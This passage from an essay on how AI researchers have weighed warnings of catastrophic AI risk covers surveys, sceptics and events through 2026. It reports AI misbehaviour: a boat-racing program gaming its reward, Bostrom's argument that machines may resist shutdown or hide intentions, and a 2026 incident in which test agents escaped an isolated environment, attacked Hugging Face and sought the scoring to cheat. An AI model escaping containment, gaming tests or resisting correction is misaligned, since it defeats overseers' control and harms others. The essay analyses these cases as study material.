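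The decision was more defensible than the outcome suggests. The syndrome affected about one vaccinated person in every 100,000 to 200,000, so vaccinating all 200 million Americans might have led to 1,000 to 2,000 cases. About 6 per cent of the patients reported by December had died, which implies roughly 60 to 110 deaths. The flu pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 Americans. Counting only lives, a chance of less than 1 per cent of a similar pandemic was enough to justify the programme if the vaccine would have prevented half that many deaths. Officials could not have calculated this in advance, because they did not know about the side effect. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but others feared that distributing it would then take too long.

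### Whether the most frightening claim always wins

If a small chance of harm can justify precautions, a sufficiently frightening claim seems certain to justify them. A one-in-a-million chance that something will kill eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and anyone who wants attention can easily claim a bigger disaster. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to make paying worthwhile.

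Precautions can do harm too. Suppose South African officials had given Duesberg a 4 per cent chance of being right. If he was right, withholding antiretroviral drugs would have spared patients a useless poison, but there was a 96 per cent chance that it would leave them to die of a treatable disease. Replacing MMR with separate vaccines, which looked harmless, would have left children unprotected for longer between injections.

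The cost of precautions also adds up. In the invented example, a government that spent £1 million guarding against each of the 194 rejected claims would spend £194 million to prevent eight harms. Even if every precaution worked perfectly, this would be worthwhile only if the eight harms averaged more than about £24 million each. Many dangers are worse than that, but a government that did this for every rejected claim would soon have to choose which ones to guard against.

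These answers do not fully meet the objection, because a large enough potential harm can justify any given precaution. The remaining defence is to ask where the probability came from. If independent evidence supports a chance of several per cent, a severe harm deserves serious attention however alarming it sounds. If somebody has guessed one in a million, multiplying that by an enormous number of deaths produces a figure no more reliable than the guess. There is no agreed point between these extremes at which precaution stops being reasonable. An inexpensive test can sometimes make the question easier by changing the estimated probability, as the Danish studies did for MMR.

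## How AI researchers received warnings before 2023

Danish researchers could test the claim about MMR because hundreds of thousands of children had already received the vaccine. But the people who warned before 2023 that machines might escape human control were mostly talking about machines that nobody had built. They argued from small programs, logic and sometimes fairy tales, and AI researchers had to decide how convincing these arguments were.

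### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as the value and mobility of the pieces. It also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

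Wiener concluded that a fast machine might do its damage before anyone understood what it was doing. He also concluded that it might pursue a poor imitation of what people wanted, so they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival.

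The checkers program showed that a learning machine could surprise its maker, but not that such a machine could be dangerous outside a game. Wiener's other examples, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, were stories.

Arthur Samuel, the man the program could beat, replied in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by the programmer's rules.

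This is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will rebel. Wiener invited readers to take his warning as one about rebellion when he compared an intelligent machine to a Greek slave who was cleverer than his Roman master. But the bottle factory in his example has no will of its own, and it ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are close to the danger Wiener had in mind.

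Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In drafts of a review, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and that his fears had proved "largely unjustified". He also pointed out that Wiener had been a poor forecaster who underestimated, in the early 1950s, how well computers would handle information. But two decades without a disaster was weak evidence against the warning, because the computers of 1981 were far too limited to test it. Samuel himself thought recent advances in microchips would have made Wiener more afraid.

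### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician, had worked on German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. His argument runs as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
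3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, later treated the growth rate as an open problem. The arithmetic resembles that of Szilard's chain reaction. Suppose that each unit of improvement lets a machine find *k* further units. After *n* rounds the total improvement is

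1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ.

The total never reaches 2 units if *k* is 0.5, but it passes 1,000 within fifty rounds if *k* is 1.1. Nobody in 1965 had a machine on which to measure *k*, so Good had shown that an explosion was possible but not that it was likely.

I. J. Good at first thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. According to the New Statesman (2023), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines. He had changed his mind about people, apparently without new evidence about *k*.

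### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of 25 leading researchers, including himself, to consider the long-term future of the field. They met at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975, shortly after halting some of their experiments. AI researchers, by contrast, openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

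*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report gave no estimate of that likelihood and said little about the reasons. Some members also wanted research to define "intelligence explosion" properly and estimate its likelihood, which is in tension with telling the public that it was unlikely.

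Doubt was reasonable in 2009, since the people giving warnings had little more evidence than Good had, and computers could barely recognise objects in photographs. The panel also recommended research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave, an inexpensive precaution that people could support without believing in an intelligence explosion.

Opinion soon began to shift. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had thought them too alarmist. He now saw a change among "a good fraction" of AI researchers, mainly because machines were finally starting to see and hear. Neural networks, which many researchers had given up on, worked well once they had far more data and computing power. Largely the same researchers had changed their minds, which does not fit Planck's principle.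 But the new evidence was about how fast AI was improving, not whether a more capable machine would be hard to control.

### *Superintelligence* and its critics

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the fullest statement of the warning up to then. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence alone would not make it benevolent. He also argued that most goals give a machine reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, an idea now called *instrumental convergence*. A machine with a slightly wrong goal might therefore resist correction, and might behave well until it was powerful enough to resist successfully. No AI system in 2014 was capable enough to test these arguments.

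Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the 2009 panel, objected that this picture "equates intelligence with autonomy". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) opened a list of sceptical researchers with his remark, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* answered with a list of researchers who took the danger seriously. The lists show only that experts disagreed. Etzioni's objection has more substance, because instrumental convergence applies to a machine that pursues goals over time, and a program that only answers questions may not do that. The disagreement is therefore partly about what people will choose to build.

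Andrew Ng, another member of the 2009 panel and by then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, made the best-known objection. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* quotes him as saying that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought the problem might become serious in hundreds of years, but he did not think it was productive to work on it yet. He also observed that translation programs had processed more text than any human could read in a lifetime and still translated much worse than humans.

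The Mars comparison depends on the assumptions that the problem is centuries away and that it would arrive gradually, as overpopulation does, so that people could deal with it when they saw it coming. Bostrom disputed the second assumption at length, and Ng did not address it in his remark.

Some people who wanted more safety research agreed with Ng that human-level AI was probably not close. Two of them wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did, but wanted to start the research early because they thought it would take several decades.

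Horvitz had meanwhile started a long-term project at Stanford, which he traced back to the AAAI panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014). The project's first report, in 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", according to a summary of Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)*. The report added that nobody had built machines with self-sustaining long-term goals, or was likely to in the near future. Few of the people who had warned about AI had claimed that the threat was imminent, so most of them could have agreed with the report's conclusion.

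### One poll and two conclusions

In March 2016 the AAAI sent its 193 fellows a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when they thought we would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) records that 80 fellows answered:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
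|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under the headline that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and 92.5 per cent of the answers fell into that category.

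In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked the fellows whether superintelligence was a threat. His figures also showed that 75 per cent of them expected it eventually. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. They added that if distant dangers were unimportant, people could ignore climate change too.

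Both sides could claim the result because 54 of the 80 fellows had chosen an answer that covers both 26 years and 500 years. Etzioni grouped these 54 with the fellows who said "never", while Dafoe and Russell grouped them with those who expected superintelligence sooner. Dafoe and Russell were right that the headline did not follow from the poll.

Their evidence was also weak. They cited a survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Only 29 of the 100 had replied, and the figure combines moderately bad outcomes with extinction. They also presented Rutherford's "moonshine" remark as a simple blunder, leaving out his qualification about the means then available.

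Etzioni apologised in November for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

### A larger survey and a hundred interviews

Katja Grace, who had studied Szilard's attempts at secrecy, led a larger survey for the research group AI Impacts in 2016. She and her colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2061. When they were asked instead about machines being able to do every occupation, the date was more than seventy years later. The two questions mean nearly the same thing, so neither date is very reliable.

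The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. The survey also described Russell's argument that a machine may do great harm while pursuing a badly specified goal. About 70 per cent called this at least a moderately important problem, but 63 per cent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Many researchers therefore gave the warning a low priority, as Ng did, but did not think it was false.

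In early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, and asked for their reactions. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) later used a language model to extract the main objections from 42 of the transcripts. Some researchers thought advanced AI was too far away to worry about, would be a tool without goals of its own, or could simply be switched off. Others thought that people exaggerated the risks or that safety work slowed progress. The analysis does not show how common each objection was.

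Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical writing by their colleagues to philosophy. This preference looks like an example of the distrust of outsiders and unfamiliar methods that Barber listed among the sources of resistance. But long chains of abstract reasoning often go wrong, and a researcher may reasonably want experiments before relying on such reasoning.

### Four kinds of objection

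Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is very worried about AI, sorted the objections into six categories in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). In a later survey, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classified them by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the sceptics are wrong. It is fairer to sort the objections by what they assert, and most of those above fall into four groups.

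Ng and Etzioni both argued that the danger was too distant. This argument depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive and a judgment about how long preparation would take. The two advocates of 2014 accepted a distant date but still wanted to begin preparing.

Some researchers objected that the warning was technically confused. Samuel thought it attributed a will to machines, and Etzioni thought it confused intelligence with autonomy. Another technical objection was that people can switch off a misbehaving machine. These objections can be right regardless of the date, and experiments can address them better than they can address the other objections.

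**Some critics called the warnings a distraction.** *AGI skepticism* records the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument that ethical concern is a scarce resource that people should not waste on unlikely futures. Ng told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that talk of evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs. Both arguments assume that people who worry about one danger worry less about another, which neither man had shown.

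Some AI researchers objected that the warnings harmed the field. Samuel wrote that Wiener's followers were doing "science and civilization a disservice", and Etzioni complained that gloomy predictions overlooked the medical errors and car accidents AI could prevent. Researchers had some reason to be nervous about publicity, since governments had cut AI funding in the 1970s after the field failed to deliver on earlier promises. But whether a warning harms the field has no bearing on whether it is true.

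### How the forecasts fared

Some of the forecasts on both sides have now come due:

| Forecast | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wiener's friends, 1960: master-level chess in 10 to 25 years | Correct (about 23 years) |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000 | Wrong |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Wrong, or at least late |
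| Etzioni's respondents, 2016: none expected superintelligence within 10 years | Correct |
| Grace's respondents, 2016: even odds of a good high-school essay by 2026 | Too slow by about three years |
| Grace's respondents, 2016: even odds of matching the best Putnam entrants by about 2050 | Too slow by about 25 years |
| Ng, 2017: perhaps hundreds or thousands of years to sentient AI | Undecided |

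The page *I. J. Good* in Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous collection of failed predictions, quotes Good's forecast. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made his own forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, adding that he would be surprised if the event came after 2030. Dafoe and Russell wrote that none of the eminent people who had raised the danger, including Good, ever called superintelligence imminent. That is defensible, since Good's forecast was for 35 years later, but it omits that his date was wrong.

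AI researchers predicted the date of superintelligence better than the people warning about it did, but they predicted some of the steps towards it badly. One such step was the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American undergraduates. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human scored 90. Ng's evidence from translation is also out of date, because programs now translate many languages about as well as professionals do. His underlying point, that humans learn from far less text than programs do, still holds.

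Investment in AI grew enormously after 2014, so the fear that warnings would cut off the field's funding was also mistaken. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what others might build, so the warnings may have sped up the development of AI.

The Stanford panel's forecast about long-term goals is harder to score. Companies now sell systems that plan and carry out tasks for hours at a time, but people still set the tasks.

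Wiener's prediction that a machine would win on points while missing the purpose came true on a small scale in 2016. Researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for its score, assuming that a high score meant finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

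## How AI researchers have received warnings since 2023

In 2016, most AI researchers assumed that machines capable of catastrophic harm were decades away. Many found that harder to believe after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within six months, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, were warning that people might lose control of AI. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, thought they were wrong.

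### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought that machines smarter than people were at least thirty years away, but he no longer thought so.

One of Hinton's reasons for concern was that computers can share knowledge much faster than people can. Bengio sets out the argument in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. Copies of a program can learn from different data and then exchange exact numbers to pool what they have learned. People have to use language, and speech carries only about 39 bits a second. Computers can exchange a billion 16-bit numbers in seconds, but conveying them at the rate of speech would take about 13 years. Hinton concluded that a machine that learned as well as a human would soon know far more than a human. This is a reason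 to expect machines to overtake people, but it does not show that people could not control them.

Bengio also described his own resistance. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the danger of machines whose goals differ from ours. He followed the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and went on with his work, "somehow looking the other way". When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for failures and found some, but over the next month or two it impressed him more and more. GPT-4 reasoned better still, and he thought its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He was now 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter calling for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4.

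Yoshua Bengio thinks researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they take comfort in reassuring arguments. In an interview for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026), he called this "motivated cognition" and said it had shaped his own research until he began to think about his children's future.

Bengio's account is unusually direct evidence that a warning was unwelcome to an expert who had to judge it. But he wrote it after he had changed his mind, and it also contains an ordinary explanation for the change. Between 2019 and 2023, the evidence about how soon Russell's argument might matter changed a great deal, though the argument itself did not. Someone who honestly expected human-level AI to take a century had less reason to worry about it.

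The same pressures can affect people who give warnings, since they also have reputations to protect. Bengio urged both sides, himself included, to examine their motives. By January 2026 he had become more optimistic "by a big margin". LawZero, the nonprofit he had founded, was working on an AI that would make honest predictions without goals of its own. He has revised his view in both directions, although the second time he was judging his own project. He admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his confidence.

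### The extinction statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

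The statement gave no probability, date or mechanism, so a researcher who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as one who put it at 50 per cent. The signatures showed that many prominent people no longer considered the subject disreputable, but not how likely they thought extinction was.

Critics objected to the statement's association with technology firms. An editorial in *Nature*, excerpted by the AI Now Institute, argued that talk of doomsday helps these firms because it encourages governments to race for such powerful machines and weakens the case for regulation. It also complained that executives and technologists were dominating the discussion and other communities were being left out. The complaint about exclusion is a good reason to include more people, but a warning of extinction does not obviously make regulation harder to defend.

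### Two surveys that seem to conflict

In 2023, Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, repeated its survey of AI researchers on a larger scale and received 2,778 responses (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered it, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent.

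The mean is so much higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 74 per cent. Their median is 5 and their mean is 16.2, but nobody gave an answer near 16. Neither figure represents what AI researchers think.

University College London asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports the results for 3,718 people:

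| Worry | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Loss of jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

More people named exaggerated claims about AI than named extinction. Karanam's subtitle answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not".

The results of both surveys can be accurate. A researcher might see a 5 per cent chance that AI eventually causes extinction and a 90 per cent chance that criminals use it for fraud on a huge scale within five years. She could truthfully tell AI Impacts "5 per cent" and tell University College London that malicious use worries her most. Her answer to University College London does not show that she is unconcerned about extinction, so Karanam's subtitle overstates the result, much as Etzioni's headline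 did in 2016. Her answer to AI Impacts also does not show that she thinks about extinction often.

The low figure also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers. She counted worries about controlling AI, and about humans losing power to it, separately from existential risk. Adding all three categories gives 8.4 per cent. The true share is probably a little lower, because some answers must have been counted more than once, as the full list of categories adds up to well over 100 per cent. Even so, more than nine in ten researchers named something else.

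### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that people will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and he wanted funding for research that would do so.

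Dietterich's point about assumptions applies less to the extinction question, which asked only about "future AI advances" and let respondents answer zero. His doubt about how carefully people answered is harder to dismiss. A busy researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely may type 1 or 5 per cent because it sounds small, with no reason to prefer it to one in ten thousand.

Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from groups that campaign on the subject. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction, and that she had written one of the best collections of arguments against expecting AI to cause it. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* she argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

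Grace ran the survey again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the extinction question had risen to 10 per cent and the mean to 18.3 per cent. When three versions of the question are combined, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

Only about 10 per cent of the people invited replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. If they were three times as likely to reply as the others, the 51 per cent would correspond to about 26 per cent of everyone invited. If unworried researchers were three times as likely to reply, it would correspond to about 76 per cent. The survey therefore does not show whether most researchers are worried, but even with a bias of this size, about a quarter would still give a chance of at least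 10 per cent.

As in 2016, the respondents were inconsistent about dates. Their forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but did not give a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2098. They probably do not have precise views about extinction either.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Worried researchers sometimes suspect that their colleagues have never studied the arguments. To test this, Field followed his analysis of the older interviews with a survey of 111 people, about 10 per cent of those he emailed. He asked how well they knew technical terms and whether they agreed with common claims about AI. The claims mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

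| Claim | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average (1–5) | Academics' average (1–5) | Industry average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

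(On the scale, 5 means strong agreement.) Some people must have agreed with both the first claim and the last, which is consistent because they could think that the danger is real but that others exaggerate it.

About 63 per cent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard the term. It is Bostrom's reason for thinking that a machine might resist being switched off. The better respondents knew the term, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

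Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but his evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that AI risk is exaggerated was only 0.23 in size, so either answer accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. It also doesn't show which came first. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, while people who find the risk far-fetched have little reason to learn the vocabulary. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship. There were at most about ten of them, but they know the terms and are very worried, so they might account for much of such a small correlation.

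A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings: three warnings, including one by Russell, and a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and only 87 people got far enough to answer the later questions. Because people read for only five minutes, the experiment does not show that the arguments fail to persuade, but it also does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if someone explained the basics to them.

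Kestin and Soares got a bigger effect from an hour-long public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the danger and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, few of them were AI researchers, and Soares was also an author of the study. The result suggests that newcomers change their minds more easily than people with settled views, but it doesn't show whether the argument was good, since a bad one could have had the same effect.

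### What researchers say in labs and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss whether AI might soon improve itself, as I. J. Good had predicted. In August and September 2025, they interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, and nine were academics.

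Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics doubted an intelligence explosion more than lab researchers did, and many of the doubts were technical. Eleven interviewees mentioned the limited supply of computing power, and five mentioned data. A PhD student argued that the hard part of research is recognising a groundbreaking idea, which even experts can rarely do in advance. If so, Good's intelligence explosion might stall.

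The two groups also described different attitudes at work. One frontier-lab researcher said that the company's leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student said that raising the subject in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said that academics are expected to criticise and seem ignorant if they don't. If academics keep quiet for such reasons, that is *self-censorship*, or withholding a view or a result for fear of social or professional consequences.

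Some of the researchers interviewed see this risk, but the interviews don't measure how often academics are penalised for speaking up. The most serious claim, that academics fear losing funding, came from a lab researcher describing universities from outside. Neither remark is as strong as the evidence about Patterson's cancelled contracts. Academics also have good reasons to be sceptical, because researchers in their field have repeatedly promised more than they delivered.

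People at the labs attributed the difference to having watched AI improve for years and seen colleagues' objections fail one after another. That experience is evidence about the pace of progress, but people may remember the objections that failed better than those that held up. Researchers who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that the labs depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

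### Why debate has changed few minds

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, recruited a small group of people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried participants were specialists in AI and related risks, while most of the sceptics were generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They debated for weeks and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Neither side moved far towards the other, which suggests that the disagreement did not come mainly from ignorance or isolation.

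People can remain far apart even when they reason well and aren't stubborn, because they start from different estimates. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe a 20 per cent chance and another gives it 0.1 per cent. Both then learn of an event that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the first should move to 33 per cent and the second to 0.2 per cent. For the second forecaster to reach even 20 per cent, the event would have to be about 250 times as likely if catastrophe is coming, and few events are that informative.

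In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* into their premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about extinction. The two conclusions were incompatible in 82 per cent of these pairs, compared with 37 per cent for arguments about jobs. The guests disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and seldom about present facts or whether extinction would be bad.

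Yann LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by other AIs, as spam filters block unwanted email. He thinks developers will find countermeasures as problems arise, and that breakthroughs will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who catalogued sceptics' objections, compares permanent control of a superintelligent machine to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require software that never has a fault, and that people would get no second chance after a fatal mistake.

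Each argument assumes something the other side disputes. LeCun's defence works only if the protective assistants are under control and early failures are survivable. Yampolskiy shows that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, but a system can have many faults, none of them fatal. Evidence about how AI systems fail, and whether people can correct them in time, would help assess both arguments.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

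Some evidence of this kind came in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the findings of two outside groups that OpenAI invited to investigate. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

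The agents did what the boat-racing program had done in 2016, but on a larger scale, and this time they harmed another company. The incident is evidence against the views that AI systems are passive tools and that developers can always contain them. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test and people stopped them.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but express fear in private. If he is right, people at the labs censor themselves too. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than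 10 per cent. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was joining OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that agrees with much of what Coxon wrote, published interviews with twelve current and former lab employees. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade acknowledged that it had found the interviewees through its own contacts and had over-represented safety researchers, so the interviews cannot show what most lab employees believe.

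The labs' leaders also began to ask for ways to slow down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, reproduced on the website of Anthropic co-founder Clark, argued that companies might be close to automating AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. It said that governments and industry might need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Hinton, Bengio, Clark and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped write a September paper on the same subject. Irving thought the companies were overstating the coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own.

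### How sceptics replied

Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that some critics called Hubinger's comments "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. A company does benefit if investors believe its products are immensely powerful. But Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a superintelligent machine, which would be a strange way to promote the company. Coxon denied that the warnings were a stunt, and he had given up his job, though Duesberg also made sacrifices for his claim.

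LeCun, who now runs his own AI company, did not change his mind. He called any estimate a wild guess but thought an AI catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Hinton has also said that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess", but in September 2026 he told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade did not seem unreasonable.

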